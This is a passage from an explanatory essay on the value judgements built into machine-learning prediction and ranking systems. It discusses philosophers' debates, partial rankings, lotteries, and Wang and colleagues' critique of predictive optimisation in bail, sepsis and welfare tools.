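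This is good advice for many software companies. A company whose software gives hospitals a probability, rather than a yes or no, lets each hospital set its own threshold. But many programs have to act on their own. Johnson gives the example of software that recognises human shapes. Being right 75% of the time may be good enough for switching on office lights, but software in a self-driving car must be right almost every time.

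Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and that accepting it could also be a mistake. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he admitted that his own view had "great difficulties". In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics found faults in Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

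The dispute matters most when the threshold is very low. If the true probability of contamination is 2.5% instead of 2%, neither the doctor nor the vet should change their decision. But if the laboratory can't tell 0.05% from 0.2%, the doctor's decision depends on how cautiously the laboratory made its estimate. Sometimes nobody knows how large the error might be. Douglas's example is the use of death certificates to count deaths from soft-tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer. The certificates are often unreliable for this disease, but nobody knows exactly how often.

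Even if a probability is perfectly accurate, someone must still decide what it should be a probability of. The doctor and the vet both wanted to know whether the vaccine contained live virus, but in the care-management example, four measures each put a different patient first, however accurate they were.

*The Myth in the Methodology* (Green and Hu, 2018) points out that judges try to balance four goals in sentencing: preventing further crimes by locking the offender up, deterring others, rehabilitation and just punishment. Only the first has a measure that suits machine learning, namely records of reoffending. A judge who sees a risk score may therefore give that goal more weight, which would change sentencing policy without public debate. Green and Hu present this as a danger and did not test whether it happens. An expert could report on all four goals, but someone would have to choose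 which goals to list, and some are hard to express as probabilities.

### How small can the value judgement be?

Johnson argues that values affect the design of learning programs as well as their use. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks parts of this argument need more support. But both treat the choice of problem as a value judgement, and they disagree mainly about the technical steps that follow.

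Sterkenburg's main example is about as uncontroversial as targets get. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from the postcodes on letters passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Somebody had to decide that reading postcodes was worth automating and that these letters were typical enough. A postal service using the network would also have to decide how many misdirected letters to tolerate. But people with very different ideas of a good life can agree on which digit is written on an envelope.

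Johnson's argument about technical steps concerns standards such as simplicity, which scientists often treat as neutral. In 1992 American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women. About twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should have been, which left many less able to drive the next morning. Johnson attributes the mistake to researchers who preferred simple theories and took men's bodies as the standard.

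Sterkenburg replies that engineers can also have factual reasons to prefer simplicity. Under certain assumptions, a program that chooses from a smaller range of models has better guarantees of accuracy on new cases. This seems right, and the Ambien dose can be criticised on purely factual grounds, since men and women process the drug differently. Values may explain why nobody checked sooner. Sterkenburg accepts that values and convenience also influence design in practice.

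### Words that describe and judge at once

Health, merit and welfare are harder to define without value judgements than postcodes are, because the words express approval. To call someone healthy is to describe their condition and also to say that it is good. Philosophers call such ideas thick concepts.

In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claims" for factual claims with at least one term that nobody can define without a value judgement. Suppose researchers want to know whether having children increases parents' wellbeing. Two teams could study the same families and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake, because one measured mood from hour to hour, which sleepless nights may lower, and the other measured a sense of purpose, which parenthood may increase.

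Alexandrova thinks scientists can still study wellbeing, but she wants them to state the value judgements in their measures, find out whether people dispute those judgements, and consult the people affected.

Others reply that people can use a definition without endorsing it. A statistician in Nevada can report that about 60,000 pupils are "at-risk" under the state's definition and still think the definition should be based on poverty. Anyone can check the count, whatever their politics. On this view, a value judgement affects which definition people choose, but not whether the resulting statement is true.

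This is a good defence of the statistician but not of the state. Nevada pays districts thousands of dollars for each pupil who meets the definition, so it has to defend the definition as a reason for spending money. Similarly, a researcher can use the liver scheme's five-year window just to describe patients, but a transplant service uses it to choose between them. Being open about the target still helps. A score labelled "predicted chance of not graduating on time" is less likely to be misunderstood than one labelled "need", and people who disagree with the target can see what to object to.

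### Can one scale rank everything?

A designer who states every value judgement openly may still be unable to rank all the options. Suppose Yara has cancer and can choose between two drugs. One would probably give her five years with constant nausea, and the other three years in which she feels well. After a lot of thought, she finds neither drug better.

The drugs do not seem to be equally good. If they were, one extra week of life should make the first drug better, but Yara finds that the extra week makes no difference to her hesitation. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such options "on a par".

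Some philosophers think instead that one drug is better but Yara doesn't know which, and others that "better" is too vague to give an answer here. If she merely doesn't know, more information could in principle produce a complete ranking, which it couldn't do if Chang is right.

The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that people can make good decisions with a partial ranking, which orders some pairs of options and leaves others open. One way to build such a ranking is to try every set of weights that seems reasonable and place an option above another only if it scores higher under all of them. Suppose a hospital predicts how much a hip operation would relieve pain and improve mobility for three patients, scoring each benefit from 0 to 100. The surgeons agree that pain relief should count for between 40% and 60% of the total, and mobility for the rest.

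| Patient | Pain relief | Mobility | Total if pain counts for 40% | Total if pain counts for 55% | Total if pain counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 80 | 40 | 56 | 62 | 64 |
| Beth | 50 | 70 | 62 | 59 | 58 |
| Carlos | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Carlos ranks last whatever weight the surgeons choose within this range. Beth ranks above Adam if pain counts for less than half, and below him if it counts for more. If the hospital publishes only the totals for 55% (62, 59 and 45), readers can't tell that Carlos's place is secure but the order of the other two depends on a disputed weight. Extra decimal places, like the five in the UK's liver scores, would not help.

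A defender of scoring can reply that with only one surgeon, either Adam or Beth must have the first operation, even if the hospital refuses to rank them. A fixed weight also means the hospital treats similar patients alike, whereas surgeons without one might favour pain relief one day and mobility the next. If the hospital publishes the weight, patients can challenge it.

These are strong reasons to have a rule, but the rule doesn't have to be a single score. The hospital could use the partial ranking to put Carlos third, then decide between Adam and Beth by waiting time or by lottery. It would still need to defend its choice of tie-breaker, but it would not have to pretend that a three-point difference shows who has the stronger claim. Yara's case is different because only she has to live with the result. She can just choose, and an official score wouldn't help her much.

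### Showing several scores

One alternative is to give the surgeon both predictions without combining them into one score. A surgeon who decides unaided already weighs pain against mobility, but has to guess how much each patient would benefit, and nobody can see the weights. Separate predictions could improve the guesses and leave the trade-off to someone who has met the patients.

The surgeon's weights could still vary from day to day, so this alternative is less consistent than a total. Green and Hu's worry about sentencing also applies here, because adding a second score doesn't protect considerations that have no score. A surgeon who knows that Beth lives alone and can't climb her stairs might give this less attention once there are two precise numbers on the screen.

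### Stopping at good enough

Another alternative is to accept any option that is good enough instead of looking for the highest score. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) suggest one version for university places and research grants: a partial lottery in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has the same chance of being selected.

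A lottery reduces the damage from a faulty score, but it can also mean choosing someone with much less need. In the tutoring example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 pupils had an expected need of 2.29, while a pupil drawn at random from the top 200 would have an expected need of only about 1. The clerical mistake reduced the top pupil's expected need to 0, but the lottery winner's would still be about 1, because the wrong pupil would win only one draw in 200. With these numbers, the lottery is better only if the chance of such a mistake is above about 57%. Asking a teacher to read the top pupil's file would be a less wasteful precaution.

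A lottery is easier to defend when nobody can tell the candidates apart. A committee that has to choose 20 students from 200 similar applicants will probably find reasons for its choices, but those reasons may be little more than taste. With a lottery, the element of chance is at least explicit. Someone would still have to set the minimum standard, though, and a lottery would waste useful information if the committee could in fact identify the best applicants. Wang and colleagues also warn against lotteries for decisions such as bail, where people have a stronger claim to equal treatment.

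### The case against predicting people's futures

Wang and colleagues go further and question whether organisations should use such predictions at all for many decisions about people. They use the term "predictive optimisation" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and then make a decision about them. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight with serious consequences, including tools for bail, child protection, hiring and lending. Developers typically promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

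The researchers raise seven objections to these promises. Four also arise in the cases of care management, transplants and hiring: a prediction doesn't show what an intervention would achieve, the target may not match the construct it is meant to measure, the training data may not resemble the people the system scores, and people may game the measure. The other three concern the limits of prediction, unequal errors between groups, and the difficulty of challenging a decision.

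Many social outcomes are hard to predict with any method. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, could use 137 pieces of information about each person. It was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a simple formula using two pieces of information was almost as accurate. In medicine, the software company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but a 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63.

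Unequal errors can arise even if the predictions are sound. Suppose that in both group A and group B, 60% of people labelled high-risk reoffend and 20% of people labelled low-risk do. Each label then means the same thing in both groups, but a larger share of group A is labelled high-risk.

| Out of 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk label, but do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
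| Everyone who does not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Share of those who do not reoffend who had a high-risk label | 33% | 11% |

People in group A who would not reoffend are three times as likely to get the high-risk label. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS in 2016 and found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have a false high-risk label. If the groups reoffend at different rates, no adjustment to the program can equalise every kind of error unless its predictions are perfect, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more. But, as Johnson notes, the same mathematics applies to a judge who decides without software.

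People need to be able to find out why a system decided against them and to correct its mistakes. The last objection is that explanations and appeals take staff time, which reduces the savings that made the software attractive. Wang and colleagues mention the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud and the government eventually resigned.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify them before use, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards. They would demand more justification from governments than from private companies, and more where the consequences are severe or people can't go elsewhere. They see little wrong with a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday.

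Some of their evidence is indirect. For a life insurance tool, for example, they relied on studies of similar products or their own analysis for all seven objections. They attribute such gaps partly to developers' secrecy. This is a fair point, and it supports the demand that developers supply the evidence.

Many of the objections also apply to people, which is a more serious difficulty. A judge who sets bail without software also predicts the future, from fewer cases and with no record of how often the predictions were right. A program could fall short of its developer's promises and still do better than the judge. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and often biased, and they say that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. So the case against a particular system depends partly on how it compares with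 what it would replace. In the care-management study, doctors who saw the scores did little to correct them, and a new label looked more promising than relying on the doctors' judgement.

The case against prediction is stronger when a simple rule could work instead. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age of 16 with a prediction of each applicant's chance of an accident, hoping for 15% fewer accidents among teenagers and 10% more teenage drivers. But wealth and neighbourhood turn out to predict accidents, so poorer teenagers lose out, and families can no longer plan for the day their child will drive. An age limit is crude, since some 15-year-olds would drive more safely than some adults. But everyone knows in advance what it requires, and it is more predictable than an examiner's opinion of who seems mature.

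Sometimes an organisation can do without both the rule and the forecast by changing the situation. A court that worries about defendants missing their hearings could help them get there instead of detaining those with high scores. This also avoids the problem that acting on many predictions changes the outcome. For example, a judge who sets a higher bail in response to a high risk score can make the defendant more likely to reoffend.

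All of these alternatives still involve a value judgement. Setting the driving age at 16 means weighing teenagers' freedom against other people's safety, just as setting a risk threshold does. But voters can understand an age limit of 16 and argue for 17 without first finding out what a model predicts.
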